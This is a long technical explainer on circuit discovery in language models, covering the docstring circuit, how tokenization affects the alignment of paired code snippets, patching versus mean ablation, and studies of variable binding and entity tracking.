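The same head therefore has two functions in a single prompt. At the comma in the definition it attends to the preceding name, and at the end of the docstring it attends to the word that followed the earlier `param`. Heimersheim and Janiak could see this because they patched each head separately at each position. Conmy and colleagues later automated the search for circuits and treated a head as one unit across the whole prompt, which saved computing time. They noted that their results could not distinguish the two functions.

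To check that head 1.4 really behaves in two ways, Heimersheim and Janiak gave the model short sequences in which a token S occurred twice, with three random words in between:

S, word 1, word 2, word 3, S

From the second S, a pure induction head would attend to word 1, and a pure previous token head would attend to word 3. When S was `param`, head 1.4 behaved much like an induction head. When S was a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When S was one of most ordinary words tested, such as `lemon` or `oil`, it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which the researchers interpreted as inactivity.

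Even the current token did not fully determine the head's behaviour. If an equals sign appeared between two commas, as in a list of arguments with default values, the head seemed to switch to induction at the second comma. A later study of the same head found other behaviours outside docstrings.

### Two heads that the corruptions did not show

To find the word after the previous `param`, head 1.4 needs information about which words follow a `param`, which an earlier head has to supply at B_doc. But `param` appears in the same positions in the clean snippet and all three corrupted ones, so patching a head whose output depends only on `param` changes nothing.

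Heimersheim and Janiak therefore ran a quick experiment in which they replaced the second `param` and checked the attention patterns of the layer 0 heads. Head 0.2 was important and attended to the preceding token, as expected. They included it in the circuit, but were less confident in it than in the heads they had found with the main corruptions.

The researchers at one point replaced `param` with `arg`, which looks like a close equivalent, and were confused by the result because they had not realised that the model treats `param` specially. Head 0.2 has a different attention pattern for certain tokens, so the substitution changed the head's behaviour as well as the word. The model also treats `self` very differently from ordinary argument names. Swapping one random name for another avoids this problem, as does leaving `self` fixed, which the template does. The researchers advised picking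 equivalent tokens when studying a specific behaviour.

Head 0.4 was found by investigating why head 1.4 attends much more to B_doc, the name in the more recent line, than to A_doc. Both names follow a `param`, so simple induction should give them equal attention. None of the corrupted snippets could explain the difference, because none of them changed the order of the lines.

Head 1.4's attention hardly changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the positional embeddings of A_doc and B_doc in its input. A positional embedding is a vector that the model adds to each token to mark its place in the text, and it had been the obvious explanation. Swapping the embeddings of whole lines made little difference either.

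The model has another source of information about position. A head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, and its attention always adds up to one. If a head gave every token the same score, the first token would receive a twentieth of its attention at position 20 and a fortieth at position 40. The first token's share therefore indicates the current position. Head 0.4 works roughly like this. Its scores are nearly constant, and the start of the text gets by far the largest share of its attention, but that share falls with distance.

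They tested the idea on a single clean snippet by swapping the attention patterns of head 0.4 at A_doc and B_doc. Head 1.4 then attended more to A_doc, the older name, than to B_doc. No choice of replacement names would have produced this swap.

### The assembled circuit

For the filled-in example, the circuit works as follows:

1. In layer 0, head 0.2 marks the names in the docstring as words that follow `param`, and head 0.4 provides information about their position. Head 0.5 transforms the vectors of the names for later use.
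2. In layer 1, head 1.4 copies information about `size` to two places: from the definition to the comma after it, and from the docstring to the last `param`. Head 1.2 slightly reduces the risk of copying a name from the docstring.
3. In layer 2, head 2.0 copies the information about `size` from the comma to `shape`.
4. In layer 3, heads 3.0 and 3.6 compare what is stored at the last `param` with what is stored at each name in the definition. Both the last `param` and `shape` now carry information about `size`, so the heads attend most to `shape` and copy it to the output.

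*Docstring official*, part of the AutoCircuit software library for finding circuits, writes this out as a list of connections. The output of head 1.4 at the last `param` feeds the queries of the argument movers, and the output of head 2.0 at C_def feeds their keys. The word C reaches their values directly and through head 0.5. Heimersheim defined the connections for Conmy and colleagues' code. The AutoCircuit version adds token positions based on its author's own reading of the post, which Heimersheim endorsed as reasonable.

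The longest chain passes through three levels of heads, such as 1.4 to 2.0 to 3.0. A three-layer model has enough layers for this, so it was surprising that the three-layer attention-only model could not do the task. Heimersheim and Janiak came to think this was a coincidence. Three-layer models with MLPs did the task well, and Nanda thought the attention-only model might have had too little data or capacity.

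### Testing the circuit on its own

The patching experiments showed that corrupting certain heads hurts the model's performance, but not that those heads are enough to do the task. To test this, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads intact (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and overwrote the outputs of all the others with corrupted activations. They then tried adding heads to the circuit and removing two heads from the full model.

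| Heads left intact | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the six names | 17% |
| The eight heads of the circuit | 42% |
| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads, 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 heads | 56% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads raise accuracy from 17% to 42%, which closes 64% of the gap to the full model's accuracy. Heimersheim and Janiak are more cautious, writing that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. Either way, a quarter of the heads account for much of the model's performance, but other heads contribute too.

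The 58% is weaker evidence of complete success than it seems. Heimersheim and Janiak chose the three additional heads because they raised the score. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seemed to matter only when the rest of the model was missing, so they may be compensating for damage caused by the test itself. The full model also contains heads that lower its accuracy, so a circuit that leaves out some helpful heads and some harmful ones can match the model's score, but the two could succeed on different prompts.

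The percentages are also imprecise. If they come from a batch of 50 prompts, as the patching results do, each prompt accounts for two percentage points. The difference between 56% and 58% is then one prompt, and the gain from head 1.0 is three prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is between 60% and 65%.

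The choice of corrupted snippets also limits this test. The overwritten heads lost information about the argument names but still received a normal docstring, with `def`, `param` and all the punctuation in place. A head that responds only to those tokens therefore kept working even when it was supposedly removed. Conmy and colleagues concluded that heads 0.2 and 0.4 make no difference under these corruptions, so the 42% is not evidence for including them.

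Heimersheim and Nanda later recommended using narrow changes to explore a circuit and a wide range of prompts to confirm it, varying everything the circuit is supposed to depend on. The three corruptions are good examples of narrow changes. A wider test would also have to vary the position of the `param` lines and the order of the arguments.

Finally, the test covered the list of heads but not the connections between them. Each of the eight heads could still receive the output of any other, including along routes outside the explanation. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to cut those routes too, but did not yet have the software. When Conmy and colleagues cut them, the model performed worse than with the eight heads and all their connections.

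## How are two snippets kept aligned token for token?

A patch at position *i* makes sense only if that position holds the same part of the code in both snippets. One of OpenAI's twenty tasks, in which the model tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, shows how easily this can fail. The clean snippet might be:

```python
current = set()
current
```

And the corrupted one:

```python
current = ""
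current
```

The right continuation is `.add` for the set and `+=` for the string. To a programmer, the snippets differ in a single value. But GPT-2's tokenizer never merges letters with punctuation, so it needs at least two tokens for `set()`, whereas two quotation marks can share one. The snippets would then line up like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | `current` | `=` | `set` | `()` | new line | `current` |
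| Corrupted | `current` | `=` | `""` | new line | `current` | (none) |

The extra token at position 4 shifts everything after it. A patch at position 5 would replace the vector the corrupted run uses to predict its answer with the vector for a line break. The output would probably change, but the researcher would learn nothing about where the model stores the variable's type. If twenty more lines of code separated the two lines, every position in them would be off by one.

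Two snippets can have the same number of tokens and still be misaligned. Suppose one replacement name in a docstring pair takes one more token than the original, and a later one takes one fewer. The totals match, but every token between the two names is shifted by one position.

A researcher could instead copy from position 6 to position 5, since both hold the final `current`. Lucchetti and Guha similarly compared programs of different lengths only at the last token. But the length of a text also affects the activations. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for nested brackets, a head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. One bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.050, and one among 21 gives 0.048. They found that this signal became so diluted in long nested lists that the full model closed one bracket instead of two. A single extra token has a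 small effect, but it is still a second difference between the snippets.

### How tokenizers split code

Many language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. To build a vocabulary, a program starts with single characters or bytes and finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text. It merges that pair into a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In Python code, `s` and `e` might merge early, then `l` and `f`, then `se` and `lf` to form `self`. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

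Common strings therefore become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. What counts as common depends on the text used for training and on the size of the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2's tokenizer and far smaller for Gao and colleagues'. Code causes four problems in particular:

- **Names that split.** `size` is probably one token in a large vocabulary, but `gusset` probably isn't, and `user_id` often splits at the underscore.
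- **Leading spaces.** Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so `size` with a space in front is a different token from `size` without one. The vocabulary may contain only one of them.
- **Indentation.** Some tokenizers use a token for every space, so moving a line one level deeper adds four tokens. Others merge a run of spaces into one token, and the same edit merely exchanges one token for another.
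- **Merged punctuation.** A small edit can regroup the characters around it. A tokenizer may treat `("` as one token in `print("total`, but split `print(f"total` into `print`, `(f`, `"` and `total`.

Leading spaces matter when choosing a template, because a word that is one token after a space may be two after a full stop. In the docstring template, every sampled argument name follows a space, both in the definition and after `:param`. In `class_init`, the task of copying an argument's name, the same name follows a space in the argument list and a full stop in `self.size`.

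The answer token also includes the space before the word. After `:param`, the model predicts `shape` with a leading space, which has a different logit from plain `shape`. If the prompt ended in a space, the tokenizer would have to represent that space separately, and the model would be continuing from a split it rarely saw in training.

Gao and colleagues had to work around several of these problems. In the string-closing task, they avoided bare quotation marks at both ends of the string by using tokens such as `("` and `")`. For the variable-type task, they say they picked sets and strings "for tokenization reasons", without elaborating. The reason seems to be that `set()` and `""` are one token each in their description of the circuit, so the pair that fails to align under GPT-2's tokenizer aligns under theirs. The answers `.add` and `+=` also have to be single tokens.

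In the bracket task, the model chooses between one closing bracket and two. A single bracket could be ambiguous, because it might close a flat list or only one row of a nested list. Gao and colleagues discuss this only briefly, but their point seems to be that `],` is a single token. If so, a row followed by another row normally ends in that token, and a lone `]` is unlikely to close a row that has more rows after it.

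### When the tokenizer defines the task

Merged punctuation shaped all of *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), a study of how CodeLlama-7b, a 32-layer code model from Meta, closes parentheses. The model's tokenizer splits `print(str(1))` into `print`, `(`, `str`, `(`, `1` and `))`. Whenever the model closed such a line correctly, it produced `))` in one step and never `)` twice.

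The researchers therefore divided the task by whether the final token of each line contained two, three or four parentheses. They generated 168 prompts with calls to `str`, `list` and `set`, opening between 2 and 12 parentheses. Each prompt began with a comment such as `#print a string 12`, because otherwise the number could have continued with more digits.

| Right token | Wrong token for comparison | Prompts | Accuracy |
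|---|---|---|---|
| `))` | `)` | 56 | 100% |
| `)))` | `))` | 84 | 76.2% |
| `))))` | `)))` | 28 | 100% |

Accuracy was lower for three closing parentheses than for four, but this is more likely to reflect the depth of nesting than the token itself. All the failures occurred in prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, and the prompts for `))))` had at most eight. Miller and colleagues could not match these ranges because the tokenizer determined which final token went with which depth.

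The paper looks for the heads responsible with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that the model uses to compute its logits, showing which tokens the component promotes directly. Two heads stood out, 30.0 and 27.24 (L30H0 and L27H24 in the paper). Both attend mainly to the innermost open function call. Head 30.0 promotes the right token in all three groups, but head 27.24 always promotes `))`, so it helps in the first group and hurts in the other two.

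The choice of wrong token affects how harmful head 27.24 appears. In the group where `)))` is correct, it is compared with `))`, the token that the head promotes. Comparing it with `))))` instead would have hidden most of the harm.

In a follow-up, *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) extended the task to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that every model's tokenizer has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses. They wrote a template for each number of parentheses, such as `print(str(str(` followed by a number from 100 to 999. All seven models scored 100% with one and two parentheses, but most did badly with three and four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

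Head 30.0 stood out again. Measured with the logit lens, it ranked the right token above the other three almost 100% of the time in all four groups, while CodeLlama as a whole averaged 96%. None of the other 1,023 heads reached even 70% in every group. Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. When they amplified the reliable components, some models' accuracy rose from 0% to around 100%. This is causal evidence, which the logit lens alone does not provide.

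Neither study needed aligned pairs for the logit lens, because it reads each prompt separately. The prompts would be awkward for patching, since each additional parenthesis to close comes with another call, and `str(` adds two tokens. An aligned pair has to remove an opening parenthesis without removing a token:

```python
print(str(12     # next: ))
print(str,12     # next: )
```

If the tokenizer keeps the comma separate from its neighbours, exactly one token differs. The second line is valid Python, but it prints the type `str` followed by the number, which few programmers would want, so a researcher would have to check that the model gives `)` the higher probability there.

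### Checking a pair

A program can check alignment before the model runs. The pseudocode below builds the list of words for one slot, then tests complete pairs. `tokenize` returns a list of tokens, and `fill` puts a word everywhere the template uses the slot.

```python
def differing(a, b):
    return [i for i in range(len(a)) if a[i] != b[i]]

def slot_words(candidates, reference, slot_positions):
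    base = tokenize(fill(TEMPLATE, reference))
    kept = [reference]
    for word in candidates:
        tokens = tokenize(fill(TEMPLATE, word))
        if len(tokens) == len(base) and \
           differing(tokens, base) == slot_positions:
            kept.append(word)
    return kept

def check_pair(clean, corrupted, right, wrong, intended):
    a, b = tokenize(clean), tokenize(corrupted)
    assert len(a) == len(b)
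    assert differing(a, b) == intended
    for snippet, tokens in [(clean, a), (corrupted, b)]:
        for answer in [right, wrong]:
            longer = tokenize(snippet + answer)
            assert longer[:-1] == tokens
```

The reference is a word, such as `size`, that the researcher has checked by eye is one token in every place. `slot_words` accepts another word only if it fits into the same positions and leaves all other tokens unchanged. Testing the word on its own would not be enough, because its tokens may depend on the space or dot before it.

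For the same reason, `check_pair` tokenizes whole snippets. If a researcher tokenized `print(` and `"done` separately and joined the results, the bracket and the quotation mark would be in separate tokens, although the tokenizer merges them in ordinary text. The model would then receive a sequence it hardly ever saw in training.

The second assertion compares the token positions that changed with those that were meant to change. It catches pairs that have equal length but are misaligned in the middle, as well as replacements that are the same word as the original. Many tokenizer libraries report which characters each token covers, so a program can compute the intended positions from the slot's location.

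The last assertion appends each answer to each snippet and checks that this adds exactly one token and leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. It rejects a prompt that ends in `print(` with `"` as the answer, because the tokenizer would merge `(` and `"` into `("`. It also rejects `print(str(1)` with `)` as the answer if the tokenizer has a token for `))`. Rai and colleagues observed that models almost never closed the parentheses correctly after departing from the tokenizer's own grouping.

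The set and string pair from the start of this section fails the first assertion because one snippet has six tokens and the other has five. Adding a blank line after the first line of the corrupted snippet might make the lengths equal, but the second assertion would then fail because position 4 would still be `()` in one snippet and a line break in the other.

A better repair uses the fact that `str()` also creates an empty string in Python:

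| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | `current` | `=` | `set` | `()` | new line | `current` |
| Corrupted | `current` | `=` | `str` | `()` | new line | `current` |

Only position 3 differs now, but the pair still fails the last assertion. GPT-2's tokenizer splits `.add` into `.` and `add`, so the answer has two tokens. Measuring only the full stop would not help much, because strings have methods too, so a full stop may follow either variable. The researcher can end both prompts with the full stop and compare `add` with a string method such as `strip`.

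The repair aligns the pair but makes the task less natural. Programmers write `""` more often than `str()`, and `strip` is only one of many methods that could follow, so fewer pairs may pass a test of whether the model knows the answer. The repair also depends on the tokenizer. In Gao and colleagues' tokenizer, where `.add` is a single token, the original pair works but the repaired one fails because its final full stop would merge with the answer.

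### Matching spans by role

Names in realistic code vary in length, and restricting prompts to single-token names excludes most of them. Some methods for finding circuits avoid the problem by ignoring token positions. They add up a component's importance over the whole prompt, or remove the component at every position, as Gao and colleagues did when pruning their models.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured what this costs. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches at once instead of carrying out each one. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is:

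effect ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, z*_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v M is the gradient of the metric M with respect to the input of v. The gradient measures how much M would change if that input changed slightly.

Adding these estimates across positions can mislead in two ways. If a connection scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the connection looks useless. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position, even if that position is the one that matters.

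Haklay and colleagues tested both problems on GPT-2 small, using English sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. Letting scores of opposite sign cancel out across positions changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1% by importance. By comparison, rankings computed the same way on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. For the problem of many small effects, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

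They then scored every connection separately at each position, including attention connections between positions. Their first test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next number has to be greater than 41. The prompts all have the same structure and number of tokens. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that ignored position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

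For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues introduced schemas. A schema divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, each of which may contain any number of tokens. "War" and "Black Plague", for example, can both fill the span for the subject of the sentence. In a docstring prompt, `size` and `user_id` could both fill the span for the name before the answer. The score of a connection between two spans is:

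score(e) = average over prompts of Σ effect(e′)

The sum is over all token-level connections e′ between the two spans in a given prompt. In experiments with two models and three tasks, circuits found this way balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits that ignored position. Schemas written and applied by a language model worked about as well as those made by people, so people don't have to label every prompt.

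A schema lines up one pair with another so that a researcher can average over them, but it doesn't solve the problem in the set and string pair. The two snippets within each pair must still match, because the formula for the effect subtracts the clean output of u from the corrupted output at the same position. With a schema, one pair could use `size` and `data` while the next used `user_id` and `user_name`, as long as both names in each pair had the same number of tokens.

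A researcher could extend the idea to the two snippets themselves, for example by copying the vector at the last token of each span. But that vector may still depend on the length of the text before it. The researcher also couldn't copy a head's whole attention pattern, because the two patterns would have different dimensions.

### Moving the docstring task to other tokenizers

The docstring task was first used on a small model from 2023, and its word lists suit that model's tokenizer. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) used the task on GPT-2 small and seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. He generated the prompts separately for each tokenizer, used only replacement words that were single tokens in that tokenizer, and discarded any pair whose snippets differed in token count. Each model received 2,000 examples for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000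 for the final test.

His method changes the model to make its circuit smaller. Each round ranks the remaining connections by attribution, removes the weakest, and trains a small set of additional weights so that the reduced model matches the original's output. It keeps the change only if accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 5% on a mixed set of other prompts. A removed connection carries its activation from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one, so a misaligned pair would feed many components activations from the wrong part of the code.

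These are the median results of three runs on the docstring task:

| Model | Connections in the full model | Connections kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 144 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,993 | 519 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20,329 | 697 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3,537 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10,745 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13,833 | 1,877 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13,833 | 475 | 1.00 |
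| Qwen3-4B | 43,993 | 608 | 0.99 |

The seven newer models could do the task almost perfectly, but GPT-2 small could not. Because the method allows only a small loss of accuracy, the errors come mainly from the full model rather than the circuit.

On average, the circuits were 2.7 times smaller than those found by a strong existing method in the unmodified models. This was the smallest gain among the four tasks that Senthil Kumar tested. For Qwen3-0.6B, the new circuit was larger, with 1,877 connections compared to 798.

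The difference between 3 connections in one model and 1,877 in another is a poor measure of how complicated the task is for each model. Accuracy on the docstring task stayed at 100% until the limit on perplexity stopped the pruning, so the limit determined the final size. The limit rarely stopped pruning in the Gemma models, whose perplexity improved during the additional training. The circuits also describe the retrained models, and some circuits depend heavily on the corrupted prompts. When Senthil Kumar replaced the removed activations with averages, docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

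Each tokenizer had its own prompts, so the choice of words could also cause differences between models. Restricting the slots to words that are single tokens in all four families' tokenizers would allow a more direct comparison of circuits. The tokenizers might still split the fixed parts of the template differently, but the two snippets in each pair would stay aligned.

The task seems to have changed. Heimersheim and Janiak added names to their definition so that counting and exclusion would fail. Senthil Kumar describes a function with four argument names, the third of which is the right answer. With four names documented in order, counting and exclusion both give the right answer, so these circuits may include components that count or exclude as well as components that match names.

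## What does patching miss when both snippets share it?

Closely matched snippets make a patch easier to interpret, but they also share more, and a patch gives no information about what they share. The proof takes two lines. Let M(a) be the metric in the clean run when a researcher overwrites a component's activation with a:

1. Copying in the corrupted activation changes the metric by M(a_corrupted) − M(a_clean).
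2. If a_corrupted = a_clean, that difference is zero.

The same argument applies to patching in the other direction and to patching several components at once. The patch has no effect however much the model depends on the component, even if setting its activation to zero would ruin every answer. The attribution patching estimate is also zero in this case.

Activations after the changed token are rarely identical in the two runs, because attention heads mix in a little information from many earlier positions. A component that does the same job in both runs therefore tends to get a small but nonzero score, and the researcher's threshold then excludes it. This is why the three main corruptions of the docstring task did not reveal heads 0.2 and 0.4.

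### The variable name in `set_or_string`

Gao and colleagues give an example from their own suite. In `set_or_string`, the task of choosing between `.add` and `+=`, the name of the variable differs from pair to pair but not within a pair:

| Pair | Clean snippet | Corrupted snippet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `current = set()` … `current` | `current = ""` … `current` |
| 2 | `names = set()` … `names` | `names = ""` … `names` |

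A researcher who varies names across pairs but keeps them the same within each pair learns nothing about how the model handles those names, because each patch copies activations only between the two snippets of one pair.

Pruning showed what patching would leave out. Gao and colleagues interpreted a two-head circuit for `set_or_string_fixedvarname`, a version in which the variable is always called `current`. Head 4.73 (head 73 of layer 4) attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again at the end of the prompt, head 6.26 uses the name as both query and key to find the token that carries the same name, then copies the type from that token to the last position.

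The following table shows what each step would contribute to a patching experiment, assuming that the heads work exactly as described.

| Step | Content in the clean run | Content in the corrupted run | Would a patch show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4.73 copies the name to the value | `current` | `current` | No |
| Head 6.26 forms its query at the last token | `current` | `current` | No |
| Head 6.26 forms its key at the value | `current` | `current` | No |
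| Head 6.26 copies the type to the last token | set | string | Yes |

Patching would identify head 6.26 as the head that moves the type. It would not show how that head finds the right token, and it would miss head 4.73.

Gao and colleagues say they are confident of the string-closing mechanism, but they present this one as what they believe after inspecting the circuit. The two heads use seven channels, which have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and the team suspects the circuit would be hard to understand without data from the task.

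### OpenAI's argument for mean ablation

Mean ablation doesn't need a second snippet. Gao and colleagues froze each removed activation at its average over the training data, which contains ordinary Python with all its variable names. Freezing head 4.73 at that average erases the name `current`, so pruning has to keep the head if the circuit depends on it.

The choice of snippets to average over matters because every snippet in the fixed-name version uses `current`. If the team had averaged over those snippets alone, the average output of head 4.73 would still have contained `current`, and pruning could have removed the head with little effect. Averaging over snippets from `set_or_string` would have mixed different names together and removed that information.

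Gao and colleagues give completeness as a main reason for preferring mean ablation to patching. In early experiments, patching made it much easier to get good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying. This can happen because, when both snippets share a variable name, the corrupted run's activations outside the circuit also supply that name, so a circuit can score well without any part that handles names.

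They also admit that mean ablation is a weaker test than they would like. Their standard is causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022), which requires, among other things, that a supposedly irrelevant activation can take any value it had on other inputs without affecting the result. Mean ablation tries only the average, and the team found the full requirement much harder to satisfy.

Suppose a circuit alone favors the right answer by a logit difference of 3. A node outside the circuit adds 4 to this difference on half of all inputs and subtracts 4 on the other half. The node's average contribution is zero, so under mean ablation the circuit always answers correctly. Under full resampling, which takes the node's value from a random input, the logit difference is +7 half of the time and −1 the other half, so half of the answers are wrong. This refutes the claim that the node is irrelevant, which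 mean ablation would support.

Chan and colleagues objected that averages can put a model into states that never occur naturally, with unpredictable effects on its performance. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the removed nodes, and that unnatural states should usually lower a circuit's score rather than raise it. This seems reasonable in general, but it does not rule out exceptions.

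Another objection is that averaging removes variation the model may rely on, as in the example with invented numbers. Gao and colleagues respond that the full model fails without the circuit. This is good evidence that the model needs the circuit, but weaker evidence that the remaining nodes contribute nothing, since the model could need those too.

### Why leave something out on purpose?

Patching misses processing that both prompts share, which can be a strength or a weakness. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that would work the same way for all political leaders. That helps a researcher who wants to know only where the model represents the person.

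Mean ablation identifies which parts are necessary, but not what each one does. For `set_or_string_fixedvarname`, the list of necessary parts includes both the parts that match names and the part that carries the type. Gao and colleagues still had to patch by hand to check each part's role, and interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time.

Patching also keeps the model closer to its normal operation, because every copied activation comes from a real prompt. Partly for this reason, Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts that could also serve as clean prompts from the same template. Experiments are needed to show how much the kind of replacement matters.

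Using more than one pair remedies the omission. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to consider everything that can vary in a task and, if necessary, to use several sets of corrupted prompts.

### An illustration with two variables

With only one variable in a snippet, a model could find the type without checking the name. A second variable makes the name necessary. The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment:

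```python
x = set()
y = ""
x
```

The next token should be `.add`. Suppose the snippets align, as they seem to with Gao and colleagues' tokenizer, and the model works like their two-head circuit. In that circuit, an early head labels each value with its variable's name, and a later head uses the name at the end of the prompt to look up the type.

The table compares this clean snippet with four corrupted ones. "Position" means the line on which the queried variable gets its value.

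| Corruption | Snippet | Next token | Type | Queried name | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the values | `x = ""`, `y = set()`, `x` | `+=` | Changes | Same | Same |
| Swap the queried name | `x = set()`, `y = ""`, `y` | `+=` | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Swap both | `x = ""`, `y = set()`, `y` | `.add` | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Swap the lines | `y = ""`, `x = set()`, `x` | `.add` | Same | Same | Changes |

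Swapping the values isolates the type. Patching shows that the type is at the value token of `x` in the early layers and at the last token after the lookup. It does not show how the model chose between the two values, because both runs use the same names.

Swapping the queried name changes only the last token, so patching any earlier position has no effect. At the last token, patching the residual stream changes the answer to `+=` at every layer. In layers before the lookup, the copied vector contains the name `y`, which leads the later head to the string. In layers after the lookup, the vector already contains the string type. Patching the residual stream therefore can't show which layer the lookup happens in.

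**Swapping both** leaves the right answer unchanged, but the pair can still show where the lookup happens. If a researcher copies the last token's vector from the corrupted run before the lookup, the clean run looks up `y`. In the clean snippet `y` is a string, so the model produces `+=`, although `.add` is right for both snippets. After the lookup, the copied vector already contains the set type, so the patch has no effect. The effect therefore disappears at the layer where the lookup happens.

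Recovery is the wrong measure for this pair because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is close to zero here. The researcher can report the change in logit difference directly. An automatic filter could also discard the pair. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses corrupted prompts that change the word, the target letter or both. It keeps a pair only if the score for the clean answer drops by more than 0.5 from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. That rule suits a study that ranks components by recovery, but it would remove every pair in which the two swaps cancel out.

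Swapping both the queried variable and the line that holds its value still leaves an ambiguity. The clean snippet queries `x`, whose value is on the first line, and the corrupted snippet queries `y`, whose value is on the second. The vector at the last token could therefore stand for "the value of `y`" or "the value on the second line".

Swapping the lines changes the position but keeps the name, which separates the two. The table below shows the model's answer after a researcher copies the last token's vector from each corrupted run into the clean run.

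| Corruption | Patch before the lookup | Patch after the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the values | `.add` | `+=` |
| Swap the queried name | `+=` | `+=` |
| Swap both | `+=` | `.add` |
| Swap the lines | `.add` if the vector holds a name, `+=` if it holds a position | `.add` |

Swapping the lines is also the only one of the four corruptions that reveals the early head. In the other three, `x` stays on the left of the first assignment and `y` on the left of the second, so the early head attaches the same names to the same positions in both runs. Swapping the lines changes its output. Copying the changed output into the clean run at both value tokens labels `set()` as the value of `y` and `""` as the value of `x`, and the model then continues with `+=`. The researcher has to patch both tokens together, because patching only one gives both values the same label.

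When a researcher can only build a pair that changes several properties at once, path patching can separate some of them inside the model. It restricts a patch to the connection between two components. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches an attention head's query separately from its value. Changing the query tests whether an earlier component affects where the head attends, and changing the value tests whether it affects what the head copies. The study reports that 38 of one model's 672 heads are enough to recover most of the behaviour. However, path patching cannot recover a difference that the pair doesn't contain.

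### Names, positions and pointers in longer lists

Real models can use both names and positions. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested three ways a model might retrieve one item that belongs with another. They used sentences rather than code, but their pairs follow the same logic as the two-variable example.

One original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run. Each mechanism predicts a different answer:

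- **Position:** the question was about the second person, so the answer is jam.
- **Name:** the question was about Ann, who loves ale in the original prompt, so the answer is ale.
- **Direct pointer:** the counterfactual answer was pie, which also occurs in the original prompt, so the answer is pie.

If the patch has no effect, the answer is "tea". In this design, a pointer to "pie" gives the same result as a vector that already contains the answer "pie", and distinguishing them required a separate experiment.

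They found all three mechanisms in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 people, position alone determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of one small Gemma model's behaviour, and the name and the pointer had more influence. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the language models' next-token distributions with 95% agreement.

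Very short snippets can be misleading. Earlier studies of two or three items found good evidence that models use position alone. A program with two variables has no middle variable, so a researcher who tested only that case might conclude that the model always retrieves values by position.

### Following a number through a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied longer programs with many variables. They trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million parameters from scratch, using 450,000 synthetic programs. A shortened program might look like this:

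```python
b = 8
k = 2
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, which is 8. The full programs have 16 assignments, and the model has to follow a chain of one to four of them while ignoring the others. Every character is one token and every assignment has the same length, so paired programs align automatically. The trained model gave the correct value for more than 99.9% of the test programs.

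In the main counterfactual programs, Wu and colleagues changed only the number at the start of the chain, for example from `b = 8` to `b = 3`. In this example, patching showed the number moving from the `8` to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and finally to the query. Head 6.5 mattered most for the first step, with a smaller contribution from 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 mattered most for the next two steps, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 moved the number to the output.

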